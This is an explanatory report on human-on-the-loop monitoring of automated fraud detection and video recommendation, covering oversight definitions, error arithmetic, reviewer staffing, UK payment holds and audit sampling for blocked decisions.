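# Human-on-the-loop monitoring of autonomous AI in fraud detection and real-time recommendation

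## Human-on-the-loop oversight and the two kinds of system it is used for

In human-on-the-loop oversight, an automated system makes and carries out decisions by itself while people monitor it and can intervene. Banks and online shops use this approach for fraud detection, and many video, music and shopping sites use it for recommendations, because both kinds of system decide in a fraction of a second and too often for anyone to approve each decision. People set the limits within which the system acts, then watch summary figures, check samples of what it did, and change it or switch it off when something looks wrong.

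The discussion below uses two examples. In the first, someone enters a card number in an online shop at two in the morning to buy a £400 phone, and a fraud system has to decide whether to allow the payment. In the second, someone opens a video app, and a recommender (the software that picks what to show) displays ten clips.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person approves or makes each decision before it takes effect. A phone payment waits until an analyst releases it, and an editor approves every video clip before viewers see it. With a human on the loop, the system decides whether each payment goes through, while the analyst monitors how many it refuses and can tighten or loosen its rules. For video recommendations, a person monitors which kinds of video are gaining views and can remove a clip or undo a recent software update. With a human out of the loop, the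 system acts with nobody monitoring it or able to intervene in time.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop oversight by the person's causal role. A human in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision. When a human is on the loop, the process produces decisions by default, and the person can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. For card payments, oversight mostly means changing the process, because the system decides each payment too quickly for anyone to intervene. An analyst who rewrites a rule, for example, corrects how the system handles every later payment.

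Baum and Laux also sort on-the-loop oversight by timing. It is synchronous when a person watches live and can stop a decision before it takes effect, asynchronous when a person reads daily logs or weekly audits and corrects future behaviour, and anticipatory when a person sets limits beforehand and revises them based on the results. Their example of anticipatory oversight is emergency braking in a self-driving car, which happens too fast for anyone to overrule, but someone who can adjust the sensitivity of the brakes still has a form of control. Payment systems and video feeds similarly make decisions too fast for a person to overrule each one, but people can adjust their settings.

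The same person can be in the loop for some of a system's decisions and on the loop for others. If the fraud system holds the phone payment for an analyst, and the shop ships nothing until she decides, she is in the loop for that payment. She is on the loop for the thousands of others that went through while she was reading it. Asking whether a product "has a human in the loop" therefore makes little sense without saying which decision is meant.

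*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux, argues against ranking human approval of each output above the ability to intervene, because a person who approves every output as a matter of routine provides no oversight. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further and object to the loop metaphor itself. They argue that writers use it to make systems look safe, much as companies use "greenwashing", and that it obscures both what the people do and what they achieve.

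That is a good reason to distrust the label, though less of one to give up the distinction. A more useful test comes from Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, who define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene in order to reduce risk. They judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The overseer needs enough understanding to see when to act and enough control to make the action count. A dashboard that nobody has the authority to act on fails the test, whatever the organisation chart calls the person in front of it. (How well people perform as monitors even when they do have the authority is a separate and less comfortable matter.)

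Some authors add a fourth position, the human over the loop, who sets a system's goals and reviews its totals without monitoring it as it runs. DPEX Network's *Part I*, an article on human oversight, uses the term for governance of the whole system. Usage is unsettled. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), treats "over" and "on" as synonyms. Baum and Laux's definition covers both roles, since a manager who resets the goals after reading the monthly totals is correcting the process. Gaube and colleagues instead divide oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of aggregate data over days or weeks, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

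### Where the idea comes from

Engineers had the idea of human-on-the-loop oversight before the phrase existed. The loop was originally a control loop, in which a machine senses the state of something, acts on it and senses again. Once computers could run such loops by themselves, the human operator moved outside them, giving instructions and reading reports. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied this arrangement for remotely operated submersibles in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, calling it "supervisory control".

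Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, explain the name by analogy with an office. A supervisor gives general directives, the staff turn them into detailed actions, and the staff then boil the results down into a summary for the supervisor. The report breaks the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps:

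1. plan what the system should do;
2. instruct the computer;
3. monitor how it carries out the instructions, making small adjustments;
4. intervene when necessary;
5. learn from the experience, so as to plan better.

Monitoring and adjusting alternate at short intervals, while learning feeds back into planning slowly. The simplest example in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses a button to stop the doors closing. A fraud team goes through the same cycle when it agrees on limits, sets them in the software, watches the refusals, switches off a faulty rule and writes a better one the following month. Sheridan and Hennessy also identified the main difficulty: the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once. They concluded that the system should present only the information needed for a decision, in the most understandable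 form, and should draw attention to conditions such as failures.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" became widely known through the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command, those that select and attack targets under an operator who can override them, and those that do so without any human input. It also quoted a US Air Force forecast that people would increasingly be on the loop rather than in it. The US Department of Defense issued a directive on such weapons in November 2012, the same month, and last updated it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the directive's categories to the same three terms.

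Human Rights Watch also counted a weapon as out of the loop if its human supervision was too limited to have an effect, a qualification that carries over to payments. One of its examples of doubtful supervision was C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operator has about half a second to veto a shot.

Current use of "human in the loop" combines several traditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term to aviation, where a person must prevent harm, to weapons, where a person must authorise an action, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. A fraud analyst reviewing a suspicious payment does all three. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described in-the-loop oversight as today's default, and many expected a move to on-the-loop. One interviewee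 from the energy industry wanted to start with people in the loop and remove them gradually as confidence grew. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems, but the term's history doesn't support this, because it has also been applied to weapons that a person can veto.

### One payment

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written by staff of the travel site Booking.com, describes how a fraud department works. The department first turns raw data into features, which are measurable facts about the payment and the person making it. For the phone, these might include the amount, the hour, the age of the account and the number of cards tried from the same device. A model then converts the features into a score, such as the estimated chance that the payment is fraudulent.

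A decision system combines the score with rules that fraud investigators write, then approves the payment, asks for more proof, holds the payment for an investigator, or blocks it. Suppose the shop approves anything below 0.10, asks for a code from the cardholder's phone between 0.10 and 0.60, sends payments between 0.60 and 0.90 to review, and blocks the rest. A score of 0.35 means the buyer has to enter a code. But if an investigator noticed a run of stolen cards last night and wrote a rule holding every phone order above £300, the payment goes to review instead.

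A score of 0.35 can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 35 of every 100 payments with that score are fraudulent. Tax and colleagues point out that calibration is hard to maintain in fraud detection because thieves change their methods and the fraud rate can shift quickly.

The system can act against an honest buyer, which is a false positive, or miss a fraud, which is a false negative. A false positive that refuses a payment is called a false decline. The buyer loses the purchase and perhaps the use of the account, and the shop loses the sale. If the system instead sends an honest payment to review, the buyer waits and an investigator wastes time. A false negative puts the loss on the cardholder, the bank or the shop, depending on who is liable. Tax and colleagues also mention a milder error, sending an obvious fraud to an investigator when the system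 could have blocked it. Most of these errors have an identifiable victim, and a refused buyer usually knows about the refusal at once.

### One feed

A recommender typically starts by cutting a catalogue of perhaps millions of videos down to some hundreds of candidates, using quick methods such as picking clips that people with similar viewing histories watched. A slower, more thorough model then ranks the candidates by predicting how likely this viewer is to click, finish or share each one. Next the system removes clips the viewer has already seen, near-duplicates and anything it has marked as breaking the site's rules. It shows the top ten that remain, records what the viewer does, and uses that record in the next round.

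Recommendation systems also make two kinds of error, but each usually does little harm. A viewer who is shown a clip she doesn't want scrolls past it. If the system leaves out a clip she would have liked, she never finds out, though its maker loses an audience. But a single video of an assault can badly distress a viewer. PDPC reasons that a wrong product recommendation does little damage because the customer still decides whether to buy, and in its worked example of an online food shop it concludes that no human intervention is necessary.

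That conclusion follows if one judges recommendations one at a time. But PDPC warns that some risks appear only at group level, and gives the example of a stock recommendation algorithm that sends so many people into the same trades that the whole market becomes more volatile. Video recommendations carry the same kind of risk. Suppose an update raises the share of crash-diet clips in teenagers' feeds from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50. A teenager who sees 100 clips a day would go from seeing one every other day to seeing two a day. A reviewer who looked at any single showing would find a legal video that some viewers enjoy, and would have no reason to object. Only someone who counts across many feeds would see the change, so a recommender that seems suited to human-out-of-the-loop operation still needs people to monitor it.

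Fraud systems also have group-level harms. For example, a slightly higher rate of false declines for customers from one country can't be seen in any single refusal. Gaube and colleagues describe group fairness as something that longer-term oversight typically monitors. Recommendation teams have to rely much more on aggregate figures than fraud teams, which also receive complaints about individual errors.

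### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall is the share of all fraud that the system flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are fraud. People often confuse the two, but they can differ widely when fraud is rare.

If a detector catches 99% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments, then in a million payments of which 1,000 are fraudulent, it would flag 990 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones.

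| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 990 out of 1,000, or 99%. Precision is 990 out of 10,980, or about 9%. More than ten of every eleven flags fall on honest customers. The detector is not badly built; honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones so heavily that 1% of them swamps 99% of the fraud. In general, with a fraud rate *p* (the base rate), recall *r* and a share *f* of honest payments wrongly flagged,

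precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half its flags to be correct at this fraud rate, the detector would have to cut *f* from 1% to about 0.1%. Overall accuracy is not a useful guide, because a detector that flagged nothing would be correct on 99.9% of payments, compared with 99% for this one.

Whether 9% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. If the system asks for a code, ten honest customers are slightly inconvenienced for each fraudster. If it blocks the transaction, the shop turns away ten honest customers for each fraud it stops. If it sends the case for review, investigators spend most of their time on innocent people, and Tax and colleagues warn that low precision causes alarm fatigue.

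The formula implies that fraud can rise sharply while the number of flags rises only slightly. If the fraud rate doubles to 2 in 1,000 and the detector stays the same, it makes 11,960 flags, of which 1,980 are right. Precision rises to nearly 17%, so the detector looks better than before. The number of flags rises by only 9%, which someone watching that count alone could easily mistake for a busy week.

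The same arithmetic applies to the automatic filter in a recommender. If very few clips break the rules, most of the clips the filter removes may be harmless, even if it removes only a small share of all harmless clips.

### Labels, label delay and drift

All of these figures depend on knowing which payments were fraudulent. This information comes from labels, which record what each case was later found to be. Tax and colleagues name two sources of labels, the verdicts of fraud investigators and outside reports, such as a notice from the card's issuer. A payment that the system blocked will never produce such a notice, so blocking payments reduces the evidence available for evaluating the system.

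Labels also arrive late. If the phone buyer was a thief, the cardholder may not notice the charge until the statement arrives and may take another week to dispute it, and the shop hears of the dispute later still. The time between the purchase and the shop learning of the fraud is called the label delay. Until it has passed, an undetected fraud looks the same as a legitimate purchase, so any figure for last week's recall is provisional and probably too high.

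A recommender has the opposite problem. It learns within seconds whether the viewer watched a clip to the end, but that label only measures attention. A person usually has to review the clip to find out whether it misled her or broke the rules, and most clips are never reviewed.

Drift is a change over time in the cases that arrive or in how their features relate to the outcome. In December, honest customers place more late-night orders for expensive phones, which changes the cases. If thieves discover that small purchases go unchallenged and switch to them, a small amount is no longer a sign of honesty, which changes how the feature relates to the outcome. Tax and colleagues call the first kind natural drift and the second adversarial drift, which is partly a response to the system's own blocks. They add that upstream models complicate matters further. If a stricter check at account registration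 keeps out the clumsier thieves, the payment model faces a different population even though the model itself hasn't changed. Video feeds also drift as tastes change and creators learn what ranks well.

Drift and label delay make each other worse. If fraudsters change tactics on Monday and labels take a month to arrive, measured recall can look good for most of that month.

### Two thresholds and two alarms

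DPEX Network gives fraud monitoring as an example of on-the-loop work, in which "analysts review alerts and intervene when thresholds are triggered". The alerts could be suspicious payments waiting in a queue or warnings that the fraud system itself is misbehaving, and the thresholds are ambiguous in the same way.

An action threshold is the score at which the system changes what it does with a single case. In the phone example, the action threshold for blocking is 0.90. An alert threshold is the value of a monitored summary figure at which a person gets a notification. The shop might set one at 0.5% for the share of payments blocked in an hour. Fraud papers often use "alert" for a single payment sent to a person, but this report calls that a flagged case and uses "alert" only for an alarm about the system as a whole. An analyst who reviews a flagged case makes a decision about one customer.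 Whoever responds to an alert has to find out whether fraud attempts have surged, a data feed has broken or a new model is faulty, and the remedy may affect every customer.

The two thresholds interact. If a manager lowers the action threshold for blocking from 0.90 to 0.80, the system blocks more payments, perhaps enough to push the hourly share of blocked payments past 0.5% and trigger the alert, even though fraud has not changed. Unless someone has recorded the threshold change, whoever receives the alert will waste time looking for new fraud.

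## When a person cannot approve each decision

An analyst cannot approve every payment herself if the system must answer before she could read the payment, or if there are more payments than her whole department could read in a day. The first problem is latency, the time between a request and its answer, and the second is volume. The two are usually discussed together, but hiring more people only helps with volume.

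### How long the system has

Stripe, which handles payments for online shops, scores each payment between the buyer's click and the confirmation. This takes less than 100 milliseconds, according to *How we built it*, an undated article by a Stripe engineer that treats 2023 as the current year. In that time, the software assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of the payment, then allows it, blocks it or sends it for extra checks.

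The card network and the cardholder's bank each use part of the time a customer waits at the checkout. In 2019 Visa reported that it had scored more than 127 billion transactions in a year, each in about one millisecond. Visa passes the score to the cardholder's bank, which approves the payment, declines it or follows it up with the cardholder. Visa's *Minute by minute*, an advertisement written after the 2024 holiday season, gives 20 milliseconds for a newer score that helps to catch thieves testing guessed card numbers. These are the companies' own figures, from pages that promote their products, and they don't cover the whole wait. But the true times would have to be hundreds of times longer than reported for a person to be able to review each payment.

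The same advertisement says that Visa's staff need 17 minutes to resolve even the most complex threats. At the 2019 volume of about 4,000 payments a second, some four million payments would go through in that time. Staff working at that speed can stop an attack under way, but they can't approve or reject each payment in it.

An instant transfer in euros within the EU now has to reach the payee within ten seconds, reports Macovei (2026), an editor at the trade publication The Paypers, citing the European Central Bank. A person can read the amount and the payee's name in that time, but can't call the customer to ask about them.

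No comparable rule sets a deadline for ranking a video feed, but a viewer expects clips as soon as she opens the app, so in practice the recommender has a fraction of a second to choose her ten. The site has much longer to decide whether a clip is fit to show to anyone, because the clips have usually been on the site for hours or days.

### How many reviewers it would take

The number of reviewers needed on a given day is

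reviewers = (cases × minutes per case) / (productive minutes per reviewer).

Suppose a hypothetical payment company handles 10 million payments a day, and each reviewer spends two minutes per payment and works seven productive hours. Reviewing every payment would take 20 million minutes a day, or about 48,000 reviewers. If the system sent only 0.5% of payments to review, the company would have 50,000 cases a day and need about 240 reviewers on duty. To cover a seven-day week with staff who work five days, it would have to employ about 330, before allowing for holidays and illness. At Visa's 2019 volume, reviewing every payment at the same pace would take about 1.7 million people a day.

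The formula doesn't account for deadlines. Even if the company hired 48,000 reviewers and one was free whenever a payment arrived, each review would still take two minutes. That is 1,200 times as long as Stripe's 100 milliseconds and twelve times the EU's limit for instant transfers. The owner of a small shop with 20 orders a day could review them all in 40 minutes, but she still couldn't answer any of them while the buyer's screen refreshes. A company that had until tomorrow evening to make 10 million salary payments would have plenty of time for each one but far too few people to review them all.

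Volume can also cause delay, because cases don't arrive evenly. The 50,000 cases average about 35 a minute, which keeps 70 reviewers busy around the clock. If exactly 70 are on duty when the rate doubles for three hours in the evening, they fall behind by 35 cases a minute, and 6,300 cases are waiting when the peak ends. A buyer whose payment joins the queue then waits three hours before a reviewer starts the two-minute check. More staff would shorten the wait, but the check would still take two minutes.

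Software can reduce the time reviewers spend on flagged cases. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical regional bank that flags 800 cases a day, about 90% of them false positives, and spends 15 minutes reviewing each. An AI assistant that groups and summarises related cases halves the number that need manual review and cuts the time for each to nine minutes. This reduces the work from 200 hours a day to 60, or from about 29 reviewers to nine, though nine minutes is still far too long for a card payment. The example is also optimistic, because the paper bases the halving on a software vendor's article about reducing the volume of computer logs, which is a different task from deciding whether a customer has committed fraud.

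### Four questions about a decision

Whether a person should approve a decision, or only monitor how the system makes it, depends mostly on how fast the decision must be made, how many such decisions there are, how bad an error is, and whether anyone can undo it. Applying these criteria to five decisions gives different oversight arrangements.

| Decision | How fast? | How many? | How bad is an error? | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
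|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £12 card purchase | Under a second | Millions a day | Slight | Usually, with a refund or a second attempt | The system decides; people monitor the totals |
| Large first transfer to a new payee | Seconds to days, depending on the law | Few | It can cost someone her savings | Rarely, once the money has gone | The system holds suspicious ones; a person decides |
| Account freeze | Seconds, if money is leaving | Few to hundreds a day | The customer may be unable to pay rent | The freeze, yes; a missed rent payment, less easily | The system freezes; a person reviews within hours |
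| One clip in one feed | A fraction of a second | Hundreds of millions a day | Usually slight | The viewer scrolls on | The system decides; people monitor the totals |
| Clip about to reach millions | Minutes to hours | Few | Possibly severe | The site can remove it, but people have seen it | A person approves it before it spreads |

The large transfer differs from the card purchase in both cost and reversibility. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster tricks the victim into sending the money. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) gives figures from the trade body UK Finance for the first half of 2026. APP scam losses were £316 million across 138,345 cases, or about £2,280 a case. Losses from unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen cards, were £343.5 million across 1.64 million cases, or about £210 a case. Losses vary widely between APP cases, since most are purchase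 scams but investment fraud accounts for the largest share of the money.

Payment firms recover little of the money stolen in authorised push payment (APP) scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, found that sending firms recovered 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and recovered something in 28% of claims. Victims got back 65% of the stolen money in the first half of 2026, according to LBC, because British rules now require payment firms to reimburse many of them. Reimbursement undoes the error for the customer, up to a limit, but the firms bear the loss and the thief still has the money.

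The two possible errors on a transfer also differ in how far anyone can undo them. A bank that wrongly holds an honest payment can release it the next day, usually at the price of some annoyance, while a bank that wrongly sends one to a thief will probably never see it again. That favours holding a doubtful transfer. (How doubtful it has to be is a matter of weighing costs, which comes up again under the actions that a system may take alone.)

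An account freeze is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. The bank can lift it easily, but the customer keeps missing payments until it does. Automated freezes at Bank of America, discussed below under legal duties, caused this kind of harm. A freeze therefore needs both a reviewer and a deadline for the review.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. They conclude that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and that human decisions should come at points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also report that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, warn of approval fatigue, in which users who face constant requests for confirmation begin to approve without looking. The warning may not fully apply to reviewing payments, which is a different job from supervising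 a software agent. If it does, an analyst who has to approve hundreds of £12 lunch payments will be less alert when reviewing a £9,000 transfer.

### Between approval and full autonomy

#### Asking the customer for more proof

A fraud system can ask the customer, instead of an analyst, to confirm a suspicious payment, as when the shop asks the phone buyer for a code. This avoids both obstacles, because each customer checks only her own payment and usually answers within a minute.

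Asking customers to confirm a payment with a code works when someone else is trying to make the payment. Macovei cites a joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require such checks. Payments abroad differ in other ways too, so the checks may not account for the whole gap. But a code is little use when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay, because she wants the payment to go through and enters the code herself. According to the same report, customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit transfer fraud in 2024, mainly because of such scams.

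Giving the customer new information may do more to prevent fraud than asking her for proof. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check the payee's name against the account number before a customer authorises a transfer. If she thinks she is paying her builder but the account belongs to somebody else, she finds out before she sends the money.

#### Holding the payment

A hold gives an analyst time she would not otherwise have. HM Treasury explains that UK law in most cases requires the money to reach the payee's account by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the law has allowed up to a further 72 hours for certain suspicious payments. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out how payment firms should use the extra time.

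Suppose that on a Thursday morning, in a week without public holidays, a customer orders a £9,000 transfer to a builder she has never paid before.

1. By the end of Friday, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. If it finds them only on Monday, it can no longer use this power.
2. Also by the end of Friday, and sooner if possible, it must tell her about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her. It says nothing if it comes to suspect that she is part of the fraud.
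3. It may then hold the payment until the end of the following Wednesday, the fourth business day after the order. It may use the time only to contact her or others who can help, such as the police or the builder's bank.
4. Once it has established that the payment should go ahead, it must send it, and can't simply wait for Wednesday.

If the delay causes her a late-payment charge or interest, the bank owes her that sum, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

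The FCA expects "reasonable grounds" to have an objective factual basis, not just speculation. It warns that an unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because even people with steady habits sometimes do something new. Firms may take the output of their fraud software into account, so a high score can help to justify a hold, but a bank that routinely held every large first transfer would struggle to show grounds for each. The power covers only sterling payments within the UK and excludes card payments that the payee initiates, so it wouldn't apply to the £400 phone.

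Banks can sometimes hold incoming payments as well. A bank that receives suspicious money must normally make it available to its customer immediately. In the FCA's view, though, the bank isn't liable for holding the money if paying it out would break the laws on money laundering or terrorist financing, or if, for reasons outside the bank's control, the responsible officer can't yet tell whether it would.

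An analyst who calls the customer during a hold often has to dissuade her from paying as well as collect facts. A customer who trusts the fraudster may insist on paying, and if the bank refuses, she may pay through another bank. Firms raised this with the FCA, which confirmed that the law doesn't prevent them from trying to change her mind. Staff who spoke to Frontier Economics called this persuasion "breaking the spell".

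The effectiveness of the four-day hold is unknown. Frontier Economics estimated that the value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the year after mandatory reimbursement began in October 2024 than in 2023. One firm that had added holds for riskier payments reported losses of about half its forecast. But that firm had also introduced new models, warnings and customer education, and Frontier Economics did not evaluate the law on delayed payments. It found that firms' stronger controls had added friction, mostly for riskier payments, but found limited evidence of wider harm to customers or businesses.

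#### Acting now and reviewing later

The decision that has to be fast often comes before the step that can't be reversed. A shop may have to answer someone buying a phone within a second, but the phone doesn't leave the warehouse until morning. If the system accepts the order and marks it for review, an analyst can still approve the shipment, or cancel it and refund the buyer, before the van is loaded. Downloads and gift cards leave no time for this review because the buyer has them as soon as the payment clears.

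If a payment goes through as soon as the system approves it, a later review can only improve how the system handles future payments. Jagtiani and colleagues suggest that a bank might commit to reviewing all payments over $100,000 within 48 hours. Those reviews would produce useful evidence about the system, but they would do little for someone whose money had already gone to a thief, because banks recover little stolen money.

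The value of later review also depends on how quickly the team can act on what it finds. Macovei writes that someone usually has to work out the pattern of the new fraud, write a rule, test it on past payments, check how many honest customers it would catch, get approval and put it into use. A well-staffed team can do this in days, but the fraud continues in the meantime. Macovei prefers software that drafts the rule for a person to approve or reject. The article relies heavily on one vendor's account of its own product to support this, but the division of labour makes sense because the team can hold back a rule that will apply to millions of payments for an hour while a person reads it, but can't delay the payments that long.

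#### Checking items before they spread

Video sites can use the same method, because they have far fewer clips than showings. Suppose a site shows clips 200 million times a day. If approving each showing took two minutes, the site would need nearly a million reviewers. But suppose people upload 200,000 clips a day and only 400 of those ever reach 10,000 viewers. The site can let the recommender show any new clip to up to 10,000 people, then stop promoting it until a reviewer has watched it. Two people could review those 400 clips in a day, since at two minutes each they take about 13 hours in total.

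A person is in the loop for the wide distribution of those 400 clips, while the system still chooses what to show each viewer. Under this limit, up to 10,000 people may see a video of an assault before a reviewer does, and a clip about this afternoon's flood may wait in the queue until nobody needs it. A lower limit protects more viewers but sends more clips to review. Reviewing clips one at a time also would not have caught the rise in crash-diet videos described earlier.

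### Whether the speed is a choice

The deadline for a payment decision comes from a law, a contract or a judgement about what customers will put up with. The usual argument for automation, that people are too slow, takes that deadline for granted. Some deadlines are physical. The gun operator in the earlier example had half a second to veto a shot because a shell was already in the air.

A legal deadline constrains a company as much as a physical one does. A European bank can refuse a suspicious instant transfer within the ten seconds, but it can't have an analyst investigate and still pay on time. Legislators chose that limit, however, and British legislators chose a longer one. Transfers in Britain usually arrive in seconds, but the general law gives banks until the end of the next business day. A London bank with good grounds for suspicion can hold the £9,000 until Wednesday.

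The 100-millisecond decision time at the checkout is mostly a commercial choice. Stripe's engineer writes that the company hopes customers won't even notice that moment. A shop could tell the phone buyer that it will confirm the order by morning. It would lose some sales, though it is hard to say how many. Visa's 2019 release cites a survey in which 51% of cardholders affected by a false decline bought the item from the same merchant with another card, but those people had been refused, and a delay might bother them less. The case for speed is much stronger at a station ticket barrier, where a minute's wait for each passenger would force the station to close.

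Jagtiani and colleagues argue that banks should deliberately slow risky payments to give a person time to step in, which they think matters more than slightly better predictions. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia published their article, but the views are the authors' own. They write that fraudsters who imitate an executive's voice or face can get money moving within 10 to 30 minutes of first contact, whereas older schemes took days. When a payment looks risky because of its size, its payee or a burst of activity, they propose that staff call the person who requested it, on a number already on file, before releasing the money. The call adds about three minutes. Large legitimate payments that used to clear in a few minutes might take 15 to 20, and the authors accept that some customers will be unhappy. They would also slow a payment and bring in a person when fraud models disagree,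 since models trained on the same past data tend to miss the same new fraud.

The reasoning is sound for large transfers, where a three-minute delay does little harm and a mistake may be permanent, but the evidence is weaker. The bank in the 90-day plan and its results are hypothetical. The main real-world support is that British losses to authorised push payment (APP) fraud fell by 2% in 2024 and the number of cases fell by 20%, after banks had invested in detecting and interrupting such payments. There was no comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise, and the four-day hold became available only in the last two months of that year. In the first half of 2026, according to LBC, cases were up 25% on a year earlier and losses were up 22%.

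Slowing payments down gives people time to review them but doesn't reduce the number of payments. If the invented company with 10 million payments a day made a three-minute call about one in every thousand, it would need about 70 people to make the 10,000 calls a day. It couldn't call about every payment, so a model would still have to choose which ones to delay. With the detector from the earlier example, about ten honest customers would wait for each fraud the company interrupted. That ratio seems acceptable for a three-minute call, but holding payments until Wednesday would require a much better detector.

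## Sampling decisions for human review

Before a bank holds payments for days because a detector flagged them, it needs to know how often the detector is wrong. Reviewing flagged cases answers only part of that question. It shows how many flags were right, but not how much fraud the system approved or how many honest customers it blocked without human review. To estimate those numbers, the team has to choose some cases for review at random.

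### What the system's own decisions hide

A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so if the system refuses a £400 phone order, the shop may never learn whether the buyer was a thief. An honest buyer may complain, but she may buy the phone elsewhere instead, and then the shop's records look the same as if the system had stopped a thief.

Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart patients, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long known of a similar problem, verification bias, in which a test's measured accuracy is distorted because doctors confirm the diagnosis in only some patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports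 that testing a credit model only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

The gap in fraud data is one-sided. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that approved cases eventually show whether they were fraudulent, while nobody can verify the blocked ones. If a team counts every blocked payment as a confirmed fraud, its precision is 100% by definition, and a new model trained on those labels gets high marks for imitating the old one. In a test from *Argo-Bench* (2026), an AI agent had to find thieves among 308 couriers whom a simulated company's risk engine had warned. It counted earlier couriers as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. Its models then scored 0.932, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, but much of that score measured agreement with the engine. (The agent's instructions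 had recommended those labels.)

Blocking also skews the training data for the next model. In the abstract of his 2015 talk *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Michael Manapat of Stripe warned that if the current model stops some types of fraud better than others, its successor will learn mostly about the types that got through.

Video sites can check their removals more easily, because a reviewer can watch a removed clip and decide whether it broke the rules. Meta's *precision metric* page explains that the company samples content it has acted on across Facebook and Instagram and estimates how much of it broke a rule. The result averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. Recommenders still have selective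 labels for taste, because nobody can observe whether a viewer would have liked a clip she never saw.

### Which sample answers which question

| Sample | How the team picks cases | Question it can answer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Highest scores first | How many of the most suspicious cases are fraud? | No evidence about the rest |
| Simple random | Every decision has the same chance | What share of all decisions are wrong? | Finds few rare errors |
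| Stratified random | At random within groups, such as score bands | How do error rates differ between groups, and what is the overall rate? | The team must know each group's size |
| Let-through | At random among payments the system would block | How many blocked payments were honest? | Some of the payments are fraudulent |

A risk-based sample is the right choice for catching fraud today. But the team can't use it to estimate recall, because the missed frauds are in the data that nobody reviewed. The team can estimate recall from an audit sample if it draws the sample at random and records each case's chance of selection. If analysts instead pick approved payments that look interesting, they can't work out how many other payments each one represents.

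The outcomes of approved payments become known without an audit, so reviewing a random sample of them mainly helps detect fraud sooner. A reviewer may spot a new kind of fraud this week instead of next month, and may also find fraud that the cardholder never notices.

Stratified sampling gets more information from the same number of checks. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) illustrates this with an opinion poll. Group A makes up 90% of a population and group B the other 10%. A policy has the support of 5% of A and 50% of B, or 9.5% overall. A simple random sample of 200 people estimates overall support to within 4.1 percentage points. Sampling exactly 180 people from A and 20 from B reduces the margin to 3.6 points, and sampling 160 and 40 reduces it to 3.4, because opinion varies more in B. With the 160/40 split, the pollster must still give A's result nine times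 the weight of B's, or the extra people from B will push the estimate up.

The same method helps with small groups of customers. If 2% of a bank's customers come from one country, a random sample of 1,000 decisions includes only about 20 of theirs, too few to tell whether the bank treats them worse. The bank can instead sample 200 decisions from that country and 800 from everywhere else, compare the two groups, and weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

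### Letting some blocked payments through

Letting through a random sample of the payments that a system would have blocked shows their real outcomes. Manapat's 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains Stripe's version with invented figures. A system scores 1,000,000 payments from 0 to 100 and would normally block the 100,000 that score above 50. It lets a random 5% of those through, and the team waits to see which are disputed.

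1. All 900,000 payments below the line go through, and 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent.
2. Of the 5,000 allowed above the line, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. The rule's precision is therefore about 80%.
3. Each of those 5,000 stands for 20 payments, so there were about 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 frauds above the line.
4. Total fraud is about 90,000, and the rule's recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 0.89.

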